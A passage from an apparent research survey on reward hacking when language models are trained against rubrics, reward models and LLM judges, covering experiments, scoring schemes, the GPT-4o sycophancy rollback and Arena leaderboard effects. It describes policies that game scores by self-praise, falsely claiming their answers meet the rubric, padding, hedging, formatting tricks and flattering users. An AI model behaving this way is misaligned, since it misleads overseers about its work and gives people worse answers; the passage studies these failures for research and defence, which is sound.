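| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each set of prompts, features with higher odds ratios led to earlier hacking. The researchers suggest that training on the rubric reinforces a feature that often accompanies good answers, so the policy soon produces it often enough to discover the bonus. Six runs are too few to establish the relationship firmly, but it held in the runs they repeated with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0.

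Once hacking began, the share of answers containing the feature usually rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. Only the three-part structure spread more slowly. When asked for it directly, Qwen3-4B produced that structure in 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Self-praise took the longest to emerge but did the most damage. On HealthBench, training without a planted bias raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while the self-praising policy scored 36.1. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, training without a bias raised the score from 31.7 to 33.3. All three policies that exploited a bias on instruction-following prompts scored below 31.7, and the self-praising one scored 23.7.

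The damage did not show up on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark, where the self-praising policy trained on instruction-following prompts scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the policy trained without a bias. The benchmark's judge may share some of the planted preferences.

Natural biases are probably harder to exploit than these. A bonus of 0.5 is large, given that an answer counted as successful if its rubric score was above 0.5. Real judges also have many weaker, overlapping biases, and the rubric judge in CHERRL presumably has some of its own.

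### Answers that claim to meet the rubric

Self-praise can also emerge without a planted bias. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, found it while comparing two ways of preparing a small model for reinforcement learning on science rubrics. In the usual method, the small model first learned to imitate complete answers written by a larger model, which had seen the rubric and been told to maximise its score. In the alternative, on-policy distillation, the small model wrote its own answers and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each next word.

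After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of answers from the model prepared in the usual way and 1.7% from the alternative. One prompt was to derive a formula in statistical physics. The first model's answer included claims that it contained the full derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric's criteria. The training judge, Qwen3-32B, gave it full marks. The other model's answer gave explicit formulas and scored 0.648.

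The researchers then had Qwen3-32B mark the flagged answers again, with instructions to ignore such claims and quote supporting text for each criterion about content. The first model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the second model's from 0.894 to 0.889. So the same judge, using the same rubric, could catch many of these claims when told to look for them. Too few of the second model's answers were marked again for its small drop to show that the new instructions were fair to honest answers.

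The difference was much smaller in a separate test with similar precautions, in which GPT-4o-mini marked every answer. For models with 7 billion parameters, the usual method scored 0.815 and the alternative 0.829. The size of the problem may therefore depend on the judge and the stage of training.

False claims of this kind also weaken the training signal. At step 600, all eight answers received full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so the rubric score provided no further training signal on those prompts.

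The researchers suspect that the habit came from the larger model's answers, which may have included such claims alongside real content. In another run, they told the larger model to write a complete answer but not to maximise the score. The small model then learned to write instructions for an answer rather than the answer itself. When asked why solid-state drives do not need defragmenting, it advised providing a quantitative example but gave no explanation, and it still scored 30 out of 30. By step 896, a search flagged 42.6% of its answers as possible outlines, and re-marking lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

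### Rubrics written by language models

Language models generated the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used for training, and a model can write a false inference into a rubric. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) looked for such faults using 169 questions that the accompanying evidence can't answer. One question asked for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The evidence reported no trials of prevention and gave no probability, but a rubric by Claude Sonnet awarded full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials existed. An answer that gave this figure scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining that the evidence gave no probability scored 36.

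For each question, one model wrote a rubric without any hint that the question was unanswerable. Claude Opus 5 then read the rubric and wrote an answer designed to score highly, and Claude Haiku 4.5 marked this answer and an honest one. Opus 5 also checked its own answer against a prepared list of claims that the evidence did and did not support. A rubric failed if that answer conflicted with the list and still scored at least as well as the honest one.

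On 150 of the questions, rubrics from 11 models failed between 8% and 26% of the time. On 45 questions chosen for their difficulty, the failure rates were 36% to 98%. Rubrics based on the prepared lists never failed on those 45 questions, as expected, because the final check used the same lists. Adding a general instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the failure rates of three models from 36% to 22%, from 42% to 36%, and from 67% to 49%. Only the drop from 67% to 49% was clearly larger than chance.

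These rates don't predict how often training would go wrong. Qin and colleagues did not train a policy, and their attacker could read the rubric, whereas a policy usually has to learn from scores alone. They also chose questions that tend to draw overconfident answers.

The rates also depend heavily on the model that does the final check. For one set of 45 rubrics, Qin and colleagues kept the answers and Haiku's scores the same and changed only the checking model. The failure rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other two models flagged all 15 answers that Opus 5 had flagged, plus others that it had accepted. The researchers also found mistakes in some of their reference answers, and don't claim to know which rate is closest to the truth.

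## Training experiments that compare scoring schemes

In theory, extra distinctions among high-scoring responses help if they are right more often than wrong. Training experiments can show whether real rubrics and reward models meet that condition. The main experiments here all used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. How GRPO works explains why the form of the score matters.

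In GRPO, the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, often eight. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Answers that scored above the average then become more probable. If seven answers score 0.80 and one scores 0.81, dividing by the standard deviation makes that gap of 0.01 produce the same training signal as a gap of 1. A continuous score can therefore train the policy strongly on a trivial difference. But if all eight answers tie, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

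### Finer criteria at the top

Zhang and colleagues refined rubrics by comparing pairs of very good answers. GPT-4.1 first wrote a rubric from the prompt alone. The researchers used it to score a pool of answers from other models, then gave GPT-4.1 the top two and asked it to turn their differences into new or sharper criteria. Repeating the process focused the new criteria on the answers that the previous rubric rated highest. In one medical case, two strong answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion that the answer must call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one of them did.

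The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on each kind of rubric, with GPT-4.1-mini as the training judge. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained models' answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model from the same family. The last column gives scores on HealthBench.

| Rubric used in training | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 5.2% | 10.8% | 5.8% | 0.172 |
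| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% | 0.300 |
| Refined with one pair from a weaker model | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% | 0.291 |
| Refined with one pair from a stronger model | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% | 0.316 |
| Refined with four pairs from the stronger model | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% | 0.335 |
| Refined with four pairs from several strong models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% | 0.351 |

One pair from the weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, barely improved the health policy's win rate and slightly lowered its HealthBench score, so adding new criteria doesn't always help. Imitating answers by the stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, without any reinforcement learning, gave higher win rates than training with the unrefined rubric on general prompts (35.9%) and in health (25.8%), though not in finance (26.0%).

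In longer runs on health and finance, policies trained on the unrefined rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and then declined rapidly in both win rate and benchmark score. The finer criteria produced with four diverse pairs delayed over-optimisation until late in training but did not prevent it.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons that produced the win rates. The researchers used one model for both tasks so that a difference between two models' standards could not explain the results, but this means the win rates can't reveal errors that GPT-4.1 makes in both roles. The benchmark scores are better evidence because experts wrote the rubrics used for them.

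Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to more accurate ranking of the best answers. But policy quality did not follow ranking accuracy exactly. The rubrics that produced the best policies agreed with GPT-4.1 on 47.9% of pairs of strong answers, slightly below the 49.2% for rubrics refined with four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Training on a greater variety of distinctions may have helped in some other way.

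These rubrics became finer, but the score was still a weighted average of the individual criteria. Zhang and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to split any criterion that contained several requirements. They acknowledge that a weighted average isn't the best way to combine criteria and leave the alternatives to later work.

### Fewer levels

Viswanathan and colleagues took the opposite approach and used their clustering algorithm to remove distinctions that a reward model can't make reliably. It estimates the uncertainty of each score from four runs of the reward model, each with a random 2% or so of the network switched off (a technique called dropout). For two answers with scores μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the algorithm treats the errors as normal and independent and calculates

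chance that the scores are within Δ = Φ((Δ − μ₁ + μ₂)/s) − Φ((−Δ − μ₁ + μ₂)/s)

where s = √(σ₁² + σ₂²) and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. It then merges answers into clusters, requiring this chance to exceed a set level for every pair in a cluster. Each cluster receives a whole-number reward according to the rank of its average score.

For the Skywork reward models, the researchers set Δ at 10 and the required chance at 80%. Suppose three answers score 4, 9 and 12, each with a standard deviation of 3. The chance that two answers' true scores differ by less than Δ is 95% for 9 and 12, 88% for 4 and 9, and 68% for 4 and 12. The algorithm joins 9 and 12 first, then can't add 4 because its chance with 12 is below 80%, so the top two answers tie and the third ranks below them. If the policy had not written the answer that scored 12, the other two would have tied.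 An answer's tier therefore depends on the other answers in its group.

The researchers chose the settings for each reward model using only 13 handwritten prompts. Clustering made training take about 15% longer.

One experiment used reward models with a planted preference for hedged language to test whether clustering limits gaming. Answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were sorted by whether they followed the prompt's instructions and whether they used words such as "possibly" and "maybe". In most training pairs, one answer was correct and the other wrong, and either both hedged or neither did. In the remaining 10% or 20%, both answers were correct or both were wrong, and the preferred one hedged. A program could check whether answers followed the instructions and count the hedging words, so measuring gaming didn't require a judge.

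With raw scores, the policies first improved at following instructions and then got worse. When 20% of the pairs favoured hedging, they learned to hedge heavily at the expense of the task. One policy at first answered a riddle with "a Casino possibly a nightclub", but later inserted "possibly" into almost every clause. With clustered scores, the policy settled on "a Casino" with little hedging. Clustering kept performance on the main task from collapsing, although it didn't remove the planted preference for hedging.

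The researchers then trained the same model against four public reward models, using two strengths of KL penalty and three random seeds. They tested it on IFEval (instruction following), GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH (competition mathematics), for a total of 24 comparisons between raw and clustered scores. Clustering was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 comparisons, and they counted the other 14 as ties.

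This standard was lenient towards clustering. With Skywork V2 and the stronger KL penalty, the average MATH score fell from 51.6 with raw scores to 33.4 with clustered ones, because the model from one of the three clustered runs answered the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question. That run increased the standard deviation so much that the comparison counted as a tie. Clustering helped most with ArmoRM, where training on the raw scores produced very unstable policies. With the stronger penalty, it raised the MATH average from 20.8 to 45.1, still below the untrained model's 47.2.

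These benchmarks measure accuracy, not gaming. The planted-flaw experiment is therefore better evidence that fewer levels reduce gaming, although the researchers designed the flaw in its reward models. They also did not train policies with a different number of levels or with fixed thresholds, so the benefit may come from how well the clusters track uncertainty rather than from having fewer levels.

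### Capped and saturating rewards

A simpler change is to limit how much an answer can gain from an extreme score. A cap, also called clipping, gives the same reward to every answer above a threshold, while a saturating reward keeps rising but more and more slowly. Kwa and colleagues noted that clipping would have prevented their policy from earning a huge reward by repeating "the".

The four replies to the man with chest pain show how the two differ. The vague, partial, sound and padded replies have proxy scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the padded one is worthless. With raw scores, average quality at the optimum of the KL-penalised objective peaks at 0.70 as the penalty strength varies. Passing each score r through the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^−(r − 1)) shrinks the padded reply's lead over the sound one from 1 to 0.15, but the sound reply's lead over the partial one only from 1 to 0.23. This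 raises the peak average quality to 0.77. Quality still falls to zero as the penalty weakens beyond that point, because the padded reply still has the highest reward.

A cap at 2 puts the sound and padded replies back in a shared top tier, where the limit is 0.95. A cap at 1 adds the partial reply to that tier, which lowers the limit to 0.68. A cap is therefore a tiered score with a single top tier, and it does well only if its threshold is set correctly.

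Neither method helps best-of-n unless it creates ties, because the same answer still ranks first. GRPO also weakens the effect of a saturating reward. If all eight answers in a group score near the ceiling, dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies the differences that the S-shaped function had compressed. With a hard cap, the answers tie exactly, so there are no differences to magnify.

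Viswanathan and colleagues tested clipping in the hedging experiment by limiting the most extreme 20% of scores. Clipping worked well when 10% of the training pairs favoured hedging, but severely harmed performance on the main task when 20% did. They suggest that clipping may sacrifice the main objective once the planted preference carries more weight. For instance, a heavily hedged wrong answer could reach the cap and tie with correct ones. Clustering performed better than clipping with the 20% mixture, so limiting extreme scores can't simply replace information about which differences are reliable.

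### Adding criteria up or requiring them together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) keeps the criteria and changes how their scores are combined. In the usual weighted average, each criterion adds a fixed share of the reward, however hard it is to meet. Deciding correctly whether a patient needs emergency care may add as much as reminding them to drink water, even though the reminder is very easy and the decision takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks. A policy that gets the decision wrong can make up the lost reward with several easy reminders.

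The researchers' alternative, ProRubric, divides the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out dangerous causes, investigating, and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. If the criteria are independent, increasing the chance of meeting one raises the average reward in proportion to the chance of meeting all the others in its group.

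Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight. Under the weighted average, raising the chance of meeting one of them by 10 percentage points always adds 0.01 to the average reward. If the criteria are instead split into two groups of five, and a group earns credit only when all five are met, the gain depends on how often the policy meets the other four. The same improvement adds 0.003 if the policy meets each of them half the time, and 0.033 if it meets each 90% of the time. Grouping therefore gives little reward for meeting easy criteria in isolation and much more for meeting the last criterion needed to complete a group.

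ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short paragraph that ends in a failure clause. This clause names something that voids the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. Without it, an answer that meets all the criteria could bury the important advice under needless material and lose no credit.

Before any training, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the rewards changed, in points out of 100.

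| Edit to the answer | Weighted average | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item from the checklist without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend an unnecessary, high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

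In this test, the weighted average rewards an answer for mentioning the right words, and grouping with joint credit removes most of that reward. But deleting the most important advice lowers the reward by only about two points even under ProRubric. Under the other two schemes, it lowers the reward by less than one point, while a paraphrase alone can shift it by about one.

They then trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps on medical prompts, with three random seeds for each reward. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the results on HealthBench for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on the benchmark's detailed criteria for each prompt. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

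| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted average | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted average, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted average, critical criteria worth three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
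| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Training on the weighted average raised coverage but halved appropriateness. Mahmoud and colleagues' policies similarly looked better when judged with the rubric than without it. Most of the drop in appropriateness came early in training. In a repeat of the experiment on 300 test prompts, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps under the weighted average, but only to 50.3 under ProRubric.

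Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. Two more obvious remedies hardly made the answers more appropriate. One was to shorten them, and the other was to use a rubric that tripled the weight of critical criteria, dropped duplicates and penalised needless tests. Given only the prompt "My baby has a fever", the policy trained on the weighted average wrote about 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria, while ProRubric's policy wrote 5,300 and met both.

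The results don't depend on one judge, although the exact scores do. DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote ProRubric's groups and marked the answers, but having another model write the groups changed appropriateness by less than two points. On answers that physicians had also marked, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with the physicians slightly less than they agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a scale similar to macro-F1). GPT-5.6-luna gave much lower scores overall, but the weighted average still came last, at 14.4, compared with 20.3 for ProRubric, 22.4 for the grouped criteria and 33.7 for the untrained model.

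Every grouped reward still left appropriateness far below the untrained model's. The group scores are added together, so a policy can still gain by writing more. When the judges compared whole answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's policy to the untrained model in about two-thirds of the pairs it decided, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80%.

The content of the criteria seems to matter about as much as how they are combined. The researchers added one criterion to every checklist, asking whether the answer addressed the question, stayed within its scope and suited the person asking. Its large weight made up between a sixth and a third of the total. Adding it raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 under the weighted average, almost as much as grouping did, and from 36.8 to 43.1 under ProRubric. The researchers don't count it as part of their method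 because it closely resembles the physicians' test. The result suggests that Mahmoud and colleagues were also right to blame what rubrics leave out.

A KL penalty worked better with joint credit than with the weighted average. At β = 0.01, ProRubric's policy scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, while the policy trained with the weighted average scored 27.9 and 27.7. ProRubric's policy lost much less than before and still learned something. At β = 0.04, both policies stayed close to the untrained model, and the advantage shrank to 4.3 points, below the minimum of 5 that the researchers had specified in advance.

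A simpler method did at least as well on these two measures. The rubric dataset came with model answers, each the best of six by rubric score. Fine-tuning the same model to imitate them raised appropriateness to 66.3 and matched ProRubric's coverage. It also lowered accuracy on medical examination questions from 65.2% to 59.5%, whereas ProRubric left it at 65.1%. Picking the best of six answers by rubric score was evidently safe here, at least when the answers were already good.

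The researchers scored answers to 200 prompts in each non-medical subject on four general criteria, one of which penalised padding. The table gives the change from the untrained model.

| Subject | Weighted average | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

The weighted average did no harm on writing tasks, and the researchers don't know why. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered little of the loss, so ProRubric's rewriting must have contributed. Science criteria often require a derivation, which a policy can't fake by mentioning a term, but policies could still raise their scores by adding correct material that nobody had requested. Readers may disagree about whether that is a fault. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the longer science answers to the untrained model's in 262 of 300 pairs,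 although it marked them down for padding.

These findings seem to conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose policies improved when GPT-4.1 added more separate criteria to a weighted average, but the two studies started from different models. Zhang and colleagues trained a base model that won only 5% to 11% of its comparisons, so almost any sensible rubric could improve it a lot. Qwen3-4B already gave fairly appropriate medical answers, which training could make worse. The judge was also given different questions in the two studies, and Zhang and colleagues didn't measure whether their policies buried important advice.

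### Half marks or pass and fail

When a group of criteria passes only if every criterion is met, partial success earns nothing. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that giving half marks for partial success can stall learning, even if the score contains no exploitable error.

Their simplest model, like that of Moya and colleagues, gives each answer its own adjustable parameter, which changes at the rate

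(probability of the answer) × (its reward − the policy's average reward)

Suppose a fully correct answer has a probability of 1% and earns a reward of 1, a half-right answer has a probability of 20% and earns 0.5, and many worthless answers share the remaining 79% and earn nothing. The average reward is 0.11. The correct answer's parameter rises at a rate of 0.01 × 0.89, or about 0.009, while the half-right answer's rises at 0.20 × 0.39, or 0.078. The half-right answer's parameter rises so much faster that the correct answer's probability falls at first.

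Once the policy almost always gives the half-right answer, the average reward is close to 0.5 and learning nearly stops, because the half-right answer no longer scores above average and the correct one is too rare to have much effect. If the half-right answer earns nothing, the average starts at 0.01, and only the correct answer scores above it. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay caused by half marks can be arbitrarily long if the correct answer is rare enough at the start. Moya and colleagues found the same advantage for common answers among accepted errors.

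The proof assumes that learning one answer doesn't affect another, which isn't true of real language models. Shang and colleagues show that if the half-right and correct answers are similar, a policy drawn to the half-right answer can still reach the correct one. If learning the two answers changes the parameters in opposite directions, the policy may never reach the correct one.

Shang and colleagues tested this on a real model by adding two instructions to each prompt, such as starting the response with a verb, and training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed. The other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. When the model initially found one instruction noticeably easier, it could end up learning only that one under the first reward, but it learned both under the second. When the two instructions were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work.

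There were exceptions in some cases where one instruction was much easier than the other. Half marks quickly taught the model to follow both, even where pass-or-fail scoring failed. A model that almost never succeeds also learns little from pass-or-fail scoring. If 1% of its answers are fully correct and it writes eight per prompt, all eight fail on 92% of prompts, and the model learns nothing from those prompts under GRPO. Shang and colleagues cite other work in which starting with partial credit and then switching to pass or fail did better than using pass or fail throughout.

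The experiment measured how fast the model learned, not whether it gamed the score. A program checked both instructions, so half marks accurately reflected partial success, and the policy that stalled was being rewarded for instructions it had followed. The result is therefore not evidence that pass-or-fail scoring resists gaming. Moya and colleagues' digit task used a pass-or-fail check, and the policy learned to pass it with answers that were nearly all wrong.

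The theory supports Zhang and colleagues' emphasis on high-scoring answers. Answers that score below the policy's current average generally lose probability, so their exact scores matter little. Shang and colleagues used this idea to improve the usual test of a reward model, which counts how often the model ranks a better answer above a worse one. Their version doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse answer still scores below the policy's average.

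One study trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, and measured improvement with another reward model as the gold score. The new test was usually better than the old one at predicting which reward model would train the best policy. Its correlation with actual improvement was still below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. A scoring scheme's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor guide to how well it will train a given model.

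### Whether the number of levels matters

The medical experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also include the closest thing to a direct test of tiered scores. The researchers varied how many levels the judge could use, both for each group of criteria and for the answer as a whole.

| Reward used in training | Levels | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRubric, each group marked separately | 2 per group | 36.8 | 35.0 |
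| ProRubric, each group marked separately | 4 per group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| All criteria rewritten as a single group | 2 | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| Original checklist, one overall rating | 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Appropriateness was nearly the same in all four cases, about 11 points higher than with the weighted average. None of these four rewards gives a fixed amount for a single criterion. Graded credit was therefore no worse than pass or fail when given for a whole group or a whole answer, but it seriously reduced appropriateness when it was the sum of many small, separate scores. The edits to the 300 clinical cases support this. Naming an item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points under the weighted average, but by only 1.8 with four levels per group and 1.4 with the overall rating.

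The main drawback of having only two levels was a weaker training signal. When the whole rubric was a single pass-or-fail group, all eight answers received the same reward on about two-thirds of prompts, which may explain the lower coverage. More levels reduce such ties, but they did not measurably reduce gaming when DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge. Another judge, Doubao-lite, rated the policy trained with four levels per group nearly 3 points higher for appropriateness than the one trained with two. However, Doubao-lite comes from the same family as the training judge and tended to score longer answers higher, and the four-level policy wrote longer answers.

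The comparison is also a limited test of scoring levels alone, because the single group and the overall rating differed in wording as well as scale, and the researchers tried the four-level version only in medicine. All four policies also scored well below the untrained model, so the table compares how much worse each policy became with training.

None of these four papers reports an experiment that trains policies on pass-or-fail, tiered and continuous versions of the same score, keeps the criteria and prompts identical, and has people judge the answers at several stages of training. Such an experiment would also need to vary where the top tier begins, since the mathematics and the clipping results both suggest that the threshold's position matters. None of the papers combines the criteria that Zhang and colleagues derived from pairs of excellent answers with a rule that an answer must meet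 all of them.

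## Observations of released systems and of people scored by thresholds

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Nobody plants the failures seen in released systems, but their causes are harder to establish than in an experiment because developers tend to change several things at once. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, then withdrew the update because it had made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. OpenAI's first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each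 week.

OpenAI trains such models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

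An invented example shows how a new signal can do this even if the old one stays just as accurate. Suppose a user describes a poor business plan. The primary signal scores a frank reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while users' thumbs ratings would score them at 0.4 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings make up 20% of the total, the frank reply wins by 0.72 to 0.58. At 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.66 to 0.64. The order flips at 37.5%, so two changes that each look harmless can together reverse it.

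The update as a whole almost certainly caused the problem, but the evidence that the thumbs signal in particular caused it is much weaker. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI offers only an "early assessment" that each change may have contributed. It doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have been the obvious test. A badly weighted reward can favour flattery from the first step of training, and OpenAI published no scores from different stages, so the case may not be over-optimisation in the strict sense.

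OpenAI's standard tests of the update generally looked good, and the small share of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The launch process had no specific test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

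The A/B test was less independent than it looks, because its measures include thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model rewarded for pleasing users in the moment should do well on these measures whether or not its advice is good. A simulated gold score that shares errors with the proxy has the same problem, except that here people made the errors. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating is also about as coarse as a score can be, and this coarseness gave no protection against flattery.

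OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behavioural faults, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, improve its standard tests and A/B experiments, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

### Public rankings by user vote

Chatbot Arena, a public website, also ranks models by users' preferences. Visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025, and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only one. In the three months leading up to the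 release of Meta's Llama 4 models, Meta had 27 private versions on the site and Google had 10. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

Publishing the best of several versions is best-of-n selection applied to whole models. Each score combines a model's true standing with chance variation in the votes, so the top score is usually partly due to chance. To measure this effect, the researchers secretly submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them.

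Chance alone could easily produce the 17-point gap. If the margins are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and the highest score among 27 identical models would on average be about 20 points too high. The paper also simulates the gain from multiple versions, but its text gives two conflicting figures, so the live test is better evidence.

LMArena's operators rejected much of this. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they said that all providers may test several versions, and that selection bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes come in. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, they also dispute that submitting more versions automatically brings an advantage, and they rank only the model a company finally releases. The blogger Simon Willison replied that this does not address the main objection, since a company can still use private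 scores to choose which version to release.

The operators are right that the margin due to luck shrinks as fresh votes accumulate. When half the votes behind a model's score are the ones that led the company to pick it and half are fresh, roughly half of that margin remains. The operators also promised to label a score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in, if more than 10 models had been tested in parallel.

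Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's own tests. One scored 1059 and the other 1097, with nine other models between them. Some of this gap is probably luck too, but any part that reflects a real preference among voters would persist however many more people voted. Whether choosing the more popular version counts as gaming depends on how well those preferences track quality, which can't be determined from the votes alone.

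Companies can also train on the data they get from the site. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all its data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. Of the questions asked in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

To test how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in how much of their training data came from the Arena. GPT-4o compared their answers on Arena-Hard, whose prompts come from the site, with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The last column gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

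| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Because the training was otherwise identical, the experiment is good causal evidence that training on Arena data raises scores on Arena-style prompts. The researchers interpret the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting, but conversational data probably wouldn't teach a model many new facts anyway, and some of the improvement in conversation may have been real. The experiment can't show that any company did the same, though the researchers think it likely.

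### A judge that preferred formatted answers

A research run that went wrong by accident shows a clearer link between a reward and a fault. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes 16 training runs, one for each pairing of four small models with four mixtures of reward. Some of the reward came from GPT-4o, which compared each answer to a question from the HotpotQA dataset with a reference answer. An answer earned 1 if GPT-4o judged it correct and 0 otherwise.

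Qwen3-4B hardly improved for about 400 steps when trained on this reward alone. Its judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions it had not trained on, then jumped from about 5% to about 95%. This did not happen in any of the other runs.

Su checked the final model on 150 SimpleQA questions by searching each answer for the reference answer or its significant words.

| Model | Judged correct | Contains the reference answer |
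|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before this training | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-4B after training on HotpotQA alone | 31.3% | 6.7% |

The 6.7% is a share of all 150 answers, though the post's opening summary wrongly calls it a share of the "correct" ones. Of the 47 answers that the judge accepted, about 15% contained the reference answer. The 95% comes from the training curve, and the post doesn't explain why the final check gave only 31.3%. By either figure, the judge's acceptance rate had risen much higher even though the answers had not improved.

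The trained model had learned a style of answering. On HotpotQA, 59% of its answers had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented section of "key context", compared with at most 13%. Random error by the judge can't explain the scores, because GPT-4o gave 95% to 97% of the answers the same mark in all five repeat markings.

To test whether the style was responsible, Su had GPT-4o reformat several models' answers without changing their content, then marked them again. The untrained model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. The hacking model gained 10 points on SimpleQA, about as much as the others, but lost 4 on HotpotQA. When a stronger model did the reformatting, the untrained model rose to 20.0% and the hacking model scored lower on both benchmarks. Su concludes that GPT-4o favours structured answers and that the hacking model had already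 fully exploited that preference.

That is probably right, but a model as knowledgeable as GPT-4o might correct an answer while reformatting it, and the post doesn't report how many reformatted answers contained the reference. A better test would use a simple program to add the headings.

Su then replaced the judge's long, example-filled instructions with a five-line prompt and saw no more reward hacking in many later runs. This doesn't show that the new prompt is safe, because hacking was also rare with the original judge, which supplied some of the reward in 12 of the 16 runs, only one of which showed reward hacking. The case shows that a pass-or-fail score can be gamed even when the judge is given the correct answer.

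### Cheating by released models in tests

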